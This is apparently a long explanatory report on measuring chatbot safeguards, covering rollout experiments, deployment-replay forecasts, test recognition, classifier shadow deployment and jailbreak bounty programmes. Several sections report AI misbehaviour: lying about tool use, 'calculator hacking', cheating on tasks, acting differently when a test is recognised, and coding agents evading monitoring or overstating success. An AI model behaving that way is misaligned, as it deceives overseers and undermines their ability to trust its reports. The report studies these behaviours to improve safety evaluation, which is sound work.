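The safeguards with the best evidence mostly add a message and leave the decision to the user, and their effects are modest. Twitter's prompt cut offensive replies by about 6%, and users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged. Koko's exchange raised the reported use of crisis services by 9 percentage points among people who answered, or about 4 points if those who didn't answer are counted as not having used the services.

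Even these figures may be higher than a typical company should expect. Employees or founders of the companies involved helped to write the Twitter, Koko and Woebot papers, and companies have little reason to publish results showing that a feature failed. Testing a feature in favourable conditions can also raise the estimate. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a Reddit experiment with 97,616 users on a feature that applies a community's rules while someone drafts a post. The experiment ran in 33 communities that had signed up or accepted an invitation, and Reddit staff helped some of them improve their rules first.

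All these experiments measured common events, and small effects on rare harms are much harder to detect. If a safeguard cut a harm found in 1 of every 100,000 conversations by 6.4%, as much as Twitter's prompt did, an experiment would need about 370 million conversations per group to detect the reduction with 80% power. A classifier that blocks harmful replies should have a larger immediate effect than a message people can ignore, so testing it would take less traffic. But experiments on polite reminders provide little evidence about how determined users would respond to such a classifier.

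## How well do offline evaluations predict behaviour after release?

Developers publish few live tests of chatbot safeguards, so most public evidence comes from offline evaluation, which means testing on written or recorded inputs without showing the output to users. Offline tests can show that one version replies more safely than another to the same inputs, but they seldom show how often a harm will occur in live use, because testers usually pick inputs that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI has tried to predict how often harms will occur by replaying real conversations through models before releasing them, and has checked its forecasts afterwards.

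### What offline tests do well

A 1% rollout step may go months without a serious request for help with a weapon. In offline evaluations, testers can write hundreds of these requests to test the safeguard directly on the most severe cases, and no user receives the reply if it fails.

In an offline evaluation, a developer can send the same prompt to both versions and compare the replies, whereas a live experiment never shows the same account's outcome under both. Each prompt acts as its own control, which removes the differences between users that add noise to a rollout.

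The value of the comparison depends on which model versions are chosen. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares two pairs of models. One pair, the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differs in safety training and in many other ways. The other pair differs only in safety training, with one model given refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The researchers gave each model about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and graded four replies per prompt.

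On openly malicious prompts, GPT-5 Thinking was safe about 10 percentage points more often than o3, but the matched models were about equally safe. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3, while the matched models differed mainly in helpfulness. Someone comparing only the released models could have credited the new training method with a safety gain that didn't appear in the matched models. The researchers suggest that stronger models learn the method better, but GPT-5's other improvements could also explain the pattern.

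Human reviewers rated the safety of each reply from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it. The released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differed by 0.13 points, and the matched models differed by 0.06. So if safe-completion training had the same effect in both pairs, it accounts for less than half of the gap between the released models.

The matched pair has only one model per method, so it can't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The comparison also measures replies to recorded prompts, not what users do after reading the replies.

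### Why a test score is not a rate of harm

OpenAI's main test set for disallowed content, called challenging prompts, consists of conversations in which its earlier models replied poorly. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, that error rates on this set "are not representative of average production traffic". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compare the test results with rates in live ChatGPT conversations.

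| GPT-5.4 | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies in live use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The test's failure rate is about 330 times the live rate for harassment and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor works for both. The test also has a higher failure rate for harassment than for sexual content, although sexual content is the more common problem in live use. The extremism test became too easy to track changes in live use. Four successive models had no failures on it, while the live rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000.

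Fixed tests can also give too favourable a picture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. But the test cases came from the same data as the training cases, and OpenAI cautions that they don't measure resistance to new attacks. The system card also notes, more generally, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

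Many tests also cover only part of the safety system. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs its disallowed-content tests on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards around it. This is a reasonable way to check the model's training, but it doesn't measure how much harm a separate classifier would prevent.

Developers can make fixed tests more realistic by building them from real failures. OpenAI built tests from incidents with a long-running model used inside the company, and found that improving the model's performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in live use. This suggests that such tests can predict the direction of a change, although they don't predict its size.

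### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues' method, called deployment simulation, replaces chosen prompts with a random sample of real ones:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Generate the next reply with the unreleased model.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
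4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and measure its rate. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including harassment, support for delusions and lying about tool use. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. AI models graded the conversations. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but a correct forecast then predicts how often the grader will flag misbehaviour, including when it is mistaken.

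#### Predicting the direction of a change

The challenging prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. Across three releases, the live rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

These percentages are less conclusive than they seem. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the only release where the researchers committed to a forecast before seeing the outcome. The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the replay was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would be right in all five about one time in 16. Three of those five cases involved extremism, where the challenging prompts predicted no change because no model had failed on any of them.

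The 13 cases also include only rates that changed a lot, and a developer can't know before release which rates those will be. The developer needs to know how often a large change follows when the replay forecasts one. In Williams and colleagues' published figures for the nine categories, the replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases. The rate moved in the forecast direction in ten of these, and it changed by at least that factor in seven. A forecast of a large increase is therefore a good reason to investigate before release, but not proof that the increase will happen.

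#### Predicting the rate itself

The researchers' main hypothesis was that the replay would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The data did not support this hypothesis. The replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Part of this difference is automatic. A forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of those 11 categories, and it is nearly right by definition in the rest.

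Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. Those forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates or the challenging prompts. The researchers then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The new forecasts did beat the challenging prompts. After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected an error, which reduced the advantage (p = 0.047). They say the final result should not count as confirmation.

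OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast.

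The replay was accurate for one category of behaviour and badly wrong for another. Lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, close to the replay's forecast of 198. A forecast that repeated the old rate would have missed the increase. The replay's worst failure was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

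#### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of live use, such as how the model's tools respond, or because users of the new model start different conversations from users of the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. The model and the users were the same, so any gap between replayed and live behaviour had to come from the replay's conditions or from chance. They then compared this result with a replay of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations. The two replays differed only in what the users and the earlier model had written.

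The replay's conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without their effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main source of these errors was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves live users, and they have since fixed this. The result is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay but can't control what users write. However, it covers only a few months of fairly similar models, and a new tool or a big jump in ability could change people's conversations far more.

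Tool responses are hardest to replay for agents that edit files and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses in a test using about 120,000 sessions between OpenAI employees and the company's coding agent. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it misidentified the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, and the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to guessing.

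#### Finding problems nobody was looking for

Researchers can search for new misbehaviour without forecasting its rate. When the researchers applied this search to a replay of GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model, so the search would have caught the problem before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so the search has been shown to work on only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

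OpenAI estimates that its experiments can detect failures as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages. A developer can look for rarer ones by generating more replies to recorded conversations, without waiting for more users, but will find a failure only if one of those conversations provokes it.

### When models recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, which would make offline results a poor guide to its behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for two signs that it was aware of being tested.

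| | Live conversations | Replayed conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning considers how someone will check or grade the answer | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of the live conversations it classed as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Recognising a test when asked is also easier than noticing one unprompted, and a model that notices may not act on it. Still, the replay comes much closer to live use on all three measures. Other developers make similar comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with live traffic by how often the Beam model mentions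 being tested, and treats a much higher rate in the safety tests as a sign that they are unrealistic.

#### Does awareness make models look safer?

Awareness of being tested often makes models look safer, but the evidence is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that edited a model's reasoning. Suppressing thoughts about being tested increased covert behaviour, and adding them reduced it. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses a related experiment in which researchers weakened internal features of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most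 small effects on answers.

The bias can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in agent safety tests and in similar situations in live use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of what the test measured raised its success rate and a wrong one lowered it. The models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly had the largest gaps.

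A new version of a model may be better than the old one at recognising tests, which could make an offline comparison between them misleading. The comparison would still be right if the test made both versions look safer by the same proportion. In a small, tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark.

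| | Claude Fable 5.1 cheats | Claude Fable 5.2 cheats | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

The newer model cheats less either way, but the improvement looks more than twice as large on the obvious test. The numbers come from a single task, which peralice chose because it seemed especially likely to show an effect, so they may not apply to other tests.

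Developers don't always report enough to show how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic found that this awareness influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

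The risk that a model will behave differently in a test matters most for safeguards that developers train into the model. There is no obvious reason why a small separate classifier that only labels messages would behave differently in a test. In a randomized rollout, both groups consist of real users, so their messages don't contain the clues that a standard test does.

### Misbehaviour rates drift within a single release

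Williams and colleagues also measured how much misbehaviour rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next. But the largest changes between releases were bigger than the largest week-to-week changes.

OpenAI sometimes changed the system prompt or other settings during a release, so not all of the variation came from users. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5.1 sample had about 200,000 conversations over four weeks. If OpenAI spread the sample evenly, a harm in 5.5 of every 100,000 replies would appear about three times a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance.

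Whatever its cause, this drift further weakens before-and-after claims. If the rate of a harm moves between 40 and 60 per 100,000 for unrelated reasons, a useless safeguard introduced after a week at 60 could appear to cut harm by a third. Drift is less likely to explain a very large fall, such as the 65% drop in poor replies about self-harm that OpenAI reported.

Drift affects replays too, because old conversations may no longer resemble current ones. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover different seasons, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

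### Can outsiders run the same test?

Real conversations are private, so outside evaluators usually can't replay them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. This makes them useful for spotting large problems but too inaccurate to estimate the effect of most safeguards. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from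 a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although chance could explain the difference. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models because its conversations come from ChatGPT.

Outsiders can also measure real use when users share their data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and others from work at Transluce, a research organisation. Severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents overstating their success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. These rates describe actual use by the people who shared their sessions, but they don't forecast a new model's behaviour or estimate a safeguard's effect.

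### Replay compared with a randomized rollout

In replay, a developer tests a safeguard by generating replies to the same conversations with and without it. If the safeguard is a separate classifier, the developer can get similar information from shadow deployment, which means running the classifier on live traffic without letting it affect the replies. But neither method shows how people respond to the safeguard.

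Suppose 1,000 users each make a harmful request. The old version answers 500 of them and the new version answers 200, so a replay of these requests shows a 60% reduction. In live use, half of the users who receive a refusal rephrase the request, and each version answers half of the rephrased requests. The old version then helps 625 users in total and the new one 400, a reduction of 36%.

A replay also starts from conversations that the old version helped to shape. If the new version would have refused the second message, the user might never have written the tenth. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. That is reassuring for forecasts of overall rates, but it doesn't show that simulated users react to a new refusal as real users would. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tests also include long conversations in which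 simulated users push the model towards harmful replies on mental health and self-harm. These tests can reveal failures that build up slowly, but they don't measure how often real conversations develop that way.

| | Fixed tests and red teams | Replay | Randomized rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| User adaptation | Only what testers think of | None, because users have already written their messages | Measured for as long as the test lasts |
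| Effects over several turns | Possible with human testers or simulated users | Usually one reply at a time | Measured |
| Attackers | Skilled testers can keep trying until they succeed | Recorded attacks, which can't change in response | Real attackers, who may move to the control group |
| Rare harm | Shows whether severe failures are possible, but not how often they occur | About 1 in 200,000 messages in OpenAI's study | Needs millions of conversations per group for a harm found in 1 of 100,000 |
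| Speed | Before release | Before release | During release, often over several weeks |
| Exposure | No users | No user sees the new replies | Some users meet the safeguard's faults first, and others wait for its protection |
| Recognisable as a test | Often | Little more than live use | No more than live use |

### How a forecast and a rollout can check each other

Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against live traffic after full release, when the model, the users and the date had all changed. A randomized rollout provides a better check because both versions run in the same weeks. The developer can record a forecast of the safeguard's effect before the rollout's first step and compare it with the difference between the two groups.

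In the self-harm example, suppose the replay forecasts that the classifier will cut harmful replies by 50%, but the reduction at the 50% step of the rollout is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 41%. Two more replays can help explain why the forecast was too optimistic. The developer first replays the old version on the control group's conversations. If the rate of harmful replies doesn't match the control group's live rate, something is wrong with the replay itself. If it does match, the developer replays the new version on conversations from both groups. People were assigned to the groups at random, so if the new version does worse on the treatment group's conversations, the safeguard probably changed what people write, for example by leading them to rephrase.

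The replay can also reveal problems with the rollout. In the scam example, the classifier stopped 40% of harmful replies, but the live test measured a 57% reduction because blocked scammers moved to control accounts and added harmful replies there. A replay of scam requests recorded before the rollout would give 40%, because scammers switching accounts later wouldn't affect it. A live effect much larger than the forecast is a reason to look for displacement, although the forecast may also be wrong.

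A replay can also help to plan the rollout, by providing the prior belief about the new version that the risk-of-ruin rule needs before the first step. The developer should allow for forecasts that are badly wrong. The calculator hacking forecast predicted a sharp fall, and a rule that relied on it would have widened the release too quickly.

The checks work only for harms frequent enough to measure. At the 1% step, the control group in the self-harm rollout would have about six harmful replies, too few to distinguish a 50% reduction from no reduction. For the rarest harms, even full deployment may never produce enough cases to test the forecast. The only guide to the method's accuracy is then its record on common harms, which may not carry over to conversations unlike any the developer has recorded.

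## What can live traffic show without withholding the safeguard from anyone?

Replayed conversations can't show how people react to a safeguard, and a randomized rollout makes some people wait for one. Several other designs use live traffic, but the developer never picks a group to go without protection that others have. A developer can run a new classifier without acting on its output, search past logs for cases where chance decided whether the model refused, or compare messages that scored just above and just below a classifier's cut-off. Each of these designs tests something narrower than a rollout does.

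### Running a classifier silently

In a shadow deployment, the new classifier's decisions have no effect yet, and everyone keeps the old safeguards.

Anthropic has published figures of this kind for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers train them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues first tried an improved version on 5,000 recorded Claude.ai conversations (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

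Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes this rise as not statistically significant. But the paper's error bars treat the refusal rates with and without the classifiers as coming from separate samples, when both came from the same 5,000 conversations. Adding a classifier to a model can only add refusals, so if the model's own replies were otherwise the same, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. The only uncertainty is then how well the sample represents other traffic, and the 95% interval for the rise is about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

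The 0.38-point figure also applies only to a classifier for chemical weapons. When the researchers used the same method for the full range of weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a true shadow deployment of a newer system. A probe that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which evaluates the user's message and the reply together. The system ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

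Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusal rate from the original system, but this compares 0.05% of queries with 0.38% of conversations, on different models and dates. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Against that version, the drop is about 32%. Two intermediate versions refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. None of these comparisons had a concurrent control, so changes in traffic could explain part of the differences.

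#### What a flag rate measures

A classifier's flag rate is an upper limit on its rate of needless blocking. A classifier that flags 500 queries in a million needlessly blocks at most 500. If the developer's limit is 1 needless refusal per 1,000 queries, the classifier passes without anyone having to read the flagged queries.

The flag rate does not show how many harmful queries a classifier misses. A classifier that never flags anything has the lowest possible rate and misses all of them. If 100 of the million queries are harmful, one classifier's 500 flags could include 90 of them and another's only 5, though both have the same flag rate.

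A developer can learn more by running the old and new classifiers on the same messages and having people review those that only one classifier flags. Suppose each flags 500 queries in a million, including 300 that both flag. Reviewers read the 400 that only one flagged and find 20 harmful queries among those flagged by the old classifier and 50 among those flagged by the new one. The new classifier therefore catches 30 more harmful queries per million, with a standard error of about 8. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many harmful queries both missed. The comparison is harder for classifiers that screen replies, because when the old one cuts off a reply, the new one can't be tested on the rest.

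#### Why users and attackers don't react

As with a replay, people can't respond to the classifier's decision if they never see it. The traffic includes messages that a refusal would have prevented and lacks the rephrased requests it would have prompted, so the flag rate could rise or fall when the classifier starts blocking.

Medical researchers make the same distinction. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess diagnostic AI, notes that silent deployment can reveal when a system's accuracy drifts, but only a study in which clinicians see its output can show whether their decisions and patients' outcomes improve. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as preparation for expensive randomized trials.

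A shadow deployment also gives attackers nothing to probe, so Anthropic separately paid people to attack its classifiers. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. In the first programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) on ten questions, and none found one. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so it was not the system behind the 0.38-point figure.

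In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration of a more usable version of the safeguard that covered chemical weapons. The company reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak in the newer system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older design had 13 in 695,000 attempts. The newer system's rate is much lower, but if both were equally robust, a result this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The prizes and half of the questions had also changed between the two tests. Testers in the same kind of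 programme had found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme later found some using automated tools.

### Natural experiments in logs

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt five times per model at the highest randomness setting tested. For 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, the AI grader's verdict differed across the five attempts, partly because the grader labelled responses inconsistently.

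Kireyev uses this randomness as a natural experiment, in which people receive different treatments nearly at random without a researcher assigning them. If two people send almost the same message and only one gets a refusal, the difference in what they do next is evidence about the refusal's effect.

#### The effect on the refused

Let Y be 1 if the user sends another message after the model's first reply, and 0 if not. Y(1) is the outcome if the model refuses and Y(0) the outcome if it doesn't. Kireyev estimates the effect on the refused:

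E[Y(1) − Y(0) | the model refused]

This effect covers only conversations in which the model refused, so it can differ from the average effect over all conversations. The logs contain Y(1), what users did after the refusal. The analyst has to estimate Y(0), what the same users would have done if the model had answered.

The method works as follows:

1. Take each conversation's first message and keep it if a moderation tool gives it a risk score above 0.01. Harmless messages mostly score near zero.
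2. Have an AI grader label the model's first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together.
4. Compare refused conversations with answered ones that have similar embeddings and risk scores.

Matching pairs each refused conversation with the most similar answered one and averages the differences in their outcomes. The method is easy to understand, but it discards every conversation without a close match.

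The main estimate instead uses all the conversations and two predictions for each. One prediction, e, is the probability that the model refuses the message. The other, m, is the probability that the user continues after an answer. With n refused conversations, the estimate is

(1/n) × [ Σ (Y − m) over refused conversations − Σ (e/(1 − e)) × (Y − m) over answered conversations ]

The first sum compares what refused users did with what the model predicts they would have done after an answer. The second sum corrects that prediction using the model's errors for answered users, giving the most weight to messages the chatbot was likely to refuse. The method is called doubly robust because, in a large sample, its estimate is correct if either the predicted behavior or the predicted chance of refusal is accurate.

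For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for a cartoon plot. The model refused nine times and answered once. In one of the refused conversations, m was 0.293 and the user left, so that conversation contributes −0.293. In the answered conversation, m was 0.371, but that user also left, so the prediction was probably too high for messages like this one. With e at 0.497, the correction is +0.367.

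#### What the logs show

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some models appear in two samples, so there are 19 model-sample combinations, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate.

| Model and sample | Change in the share who continue, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
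| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
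| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven cases, a refusal reduced continued use by 3 to 17 points. The other six intervals include zero, but they are not equally informative. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini rules out a loss of more than 0.7 points, while the interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo is compatible with a moderate loss or a very large gain.

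Adjusting for message content made a big difference in some cases. Koala users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but most of that gap disappeared in comparisons of similar messages. People who send risky messages tend to leave early whatever the reply.

Accounting for repeat users mattered just as much. Grouping GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations by user made the standard error about 6.5 times larger. Treating them as independent would have produced an apparently clear gain, with an interval of +6.0 to +10.3.

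#### Does chance really decide who gets a refusal?

The method assumes that, among messages with similar content and risk scores, nothing that affects refusal also affects whether the user continues. If the model detects a sign of a jailbreak attempt that the embedding misses, and people who attempt jailbreaks are also more persistent, the estimate is biased.

One way to examine the assumption is to check how predictable refusals are. In all nine WildChat results, a statistical model given one refused and one answered message rated the refused one as more likely to be refused 88–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chance therefore played little part in whether most messages were refused, and the estimate relies heavily on the two predictions. Reassuringly, keeping only messages with a predicted refusal probability between 10% and 90% changed none of the 13 estimates by more than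 about 3 points.

Another weakness of the matched pairs is that, in the three largest samples, both conversations in 77–84% of pairs came from the same user, who had often pasted in the same prompt twice. If someone retries a refused request in a new conversation, the first conversation counts as abandoned even though the person never left. When Kireyev paired only different users, the loss for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo grew from 12 to 28 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain shrank from 7 points to 2. The messages in these pairs were less alike, so it isn't clear which comparison is more accurate. Both show a loss for GPT-4 Turbo, so the direction of that result seems more certain than its size.

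Kireyev also calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the matched results. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal within a pair. The main method found no clear effect in two of those six, so only four of the seven losses pass this test. When a different AI grader relabelled the replies, six of the seven losses remained statistically significant, before allowing for repeat users.

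A developer could make the method more reliable than an outsider can by sending each recorded message to the same model 20 or more times, with the original settings, and counting the refusals. This measures the refusal probability directly. If the model's only input was the message, then among conversations with equal refusal probabilities, chance alone would determine which ones got a refusal.

Even then, the result would cover only requests on which the model gives unstable verdicts. One of the models Larsen studied gave unstable verdicts on 89% of prompts about copyrighted material but on none of the 15 about self-harm. If the models in the self-harm example behave similarly, their logs would contain almost no cases to analyse as a natural experiment.

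#### Continued use is not harm

*RAW* measures whether people send another message, which can be good or bad. An AI grader sorted the messages that users sent after a refusal. Leaving out empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% escalated with jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5% that used such tactics after an answer. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, 41% of the follow-ups were empty, which made the model reply again. In a spot check, that new reply often contained what the model had just refused to give.

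A fall in continued use could therefore mean that a refusal annoyed an honest user or that it stopped a misuser. To measure safety, a developer would need a different outcome, such as whether the account obtained the harmful content anywhere within the next week. The design is best suited to the narrower question of what people with borderline requests do after the refusals a product already gives.

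### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

A classifier with a fixed cut-off allows a comparison even though its decisions don't vary from one run to the next, as a chatbot's can. If a product blocks every message that scores 0.90 or more, it blocks one that scores 0.901 and allows one that scores 0.899, although the two are nearly alike. A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes just above and just below the cut-off.

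Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used this design at Facebook in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, partly because a randomized test would have meant leaving harmful comments up, which malicious users might have exploited. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed one cut-off, Facebook hid the comment from the default view. If it passed a higher one, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. The data covered 412 million comments by adult users in the United States from June to August 2022.

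The cut-off didn't settle every case, because user reports led Facebook to delete some comments that scored below it, and other systems spared some that scored above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing one jump by another:

effect of deletion = (jump in the average outcome at the cut-off) / (jump in the share of comments deleted at the cut-off)

Suppose the share of comments deleted rises from 30% to 80% at the cut-off, and the number of later violations per author falls from 0.23 to 0.17. Dividing the fall of 0.06 by the 0.5 rise in the share deleted gives an effect of 0.12 fewer violations per author. This estimate applies to comments that Facebook deleted only because they crossed the cut-off.

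The real estimates for deletion were:

| | Average just below the cut-off | Change due to deletion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Author's later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, first-time offenders, 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| All the author's later comments and posts, first-time offenders, 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Later comments in the thread that Facebook hid or deleted, threads of up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
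| All later comments in the thread, threads of up to 20 comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |

Deletion also reduced violations by other people in short threads, an effect that a comparison of individual users could have missed. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no significant effect anywhere.

Part of the improvement came from people writing less. Deletion cut later violations in short threads by about 63%, but it also cut comments of all kinds by almost half. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that users gradually returned to commenting while continuing to break fewer rules. The evidence that they returned to commenting is weak. After 28 days, the estimated change in the number of comments was −2.0, with an interval from −10.1 to +6.1, which includes the drop seen in the first week. The fall in violations at 28 days was clearer, at 0.19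 per user (interval 0.09 to 0.29).

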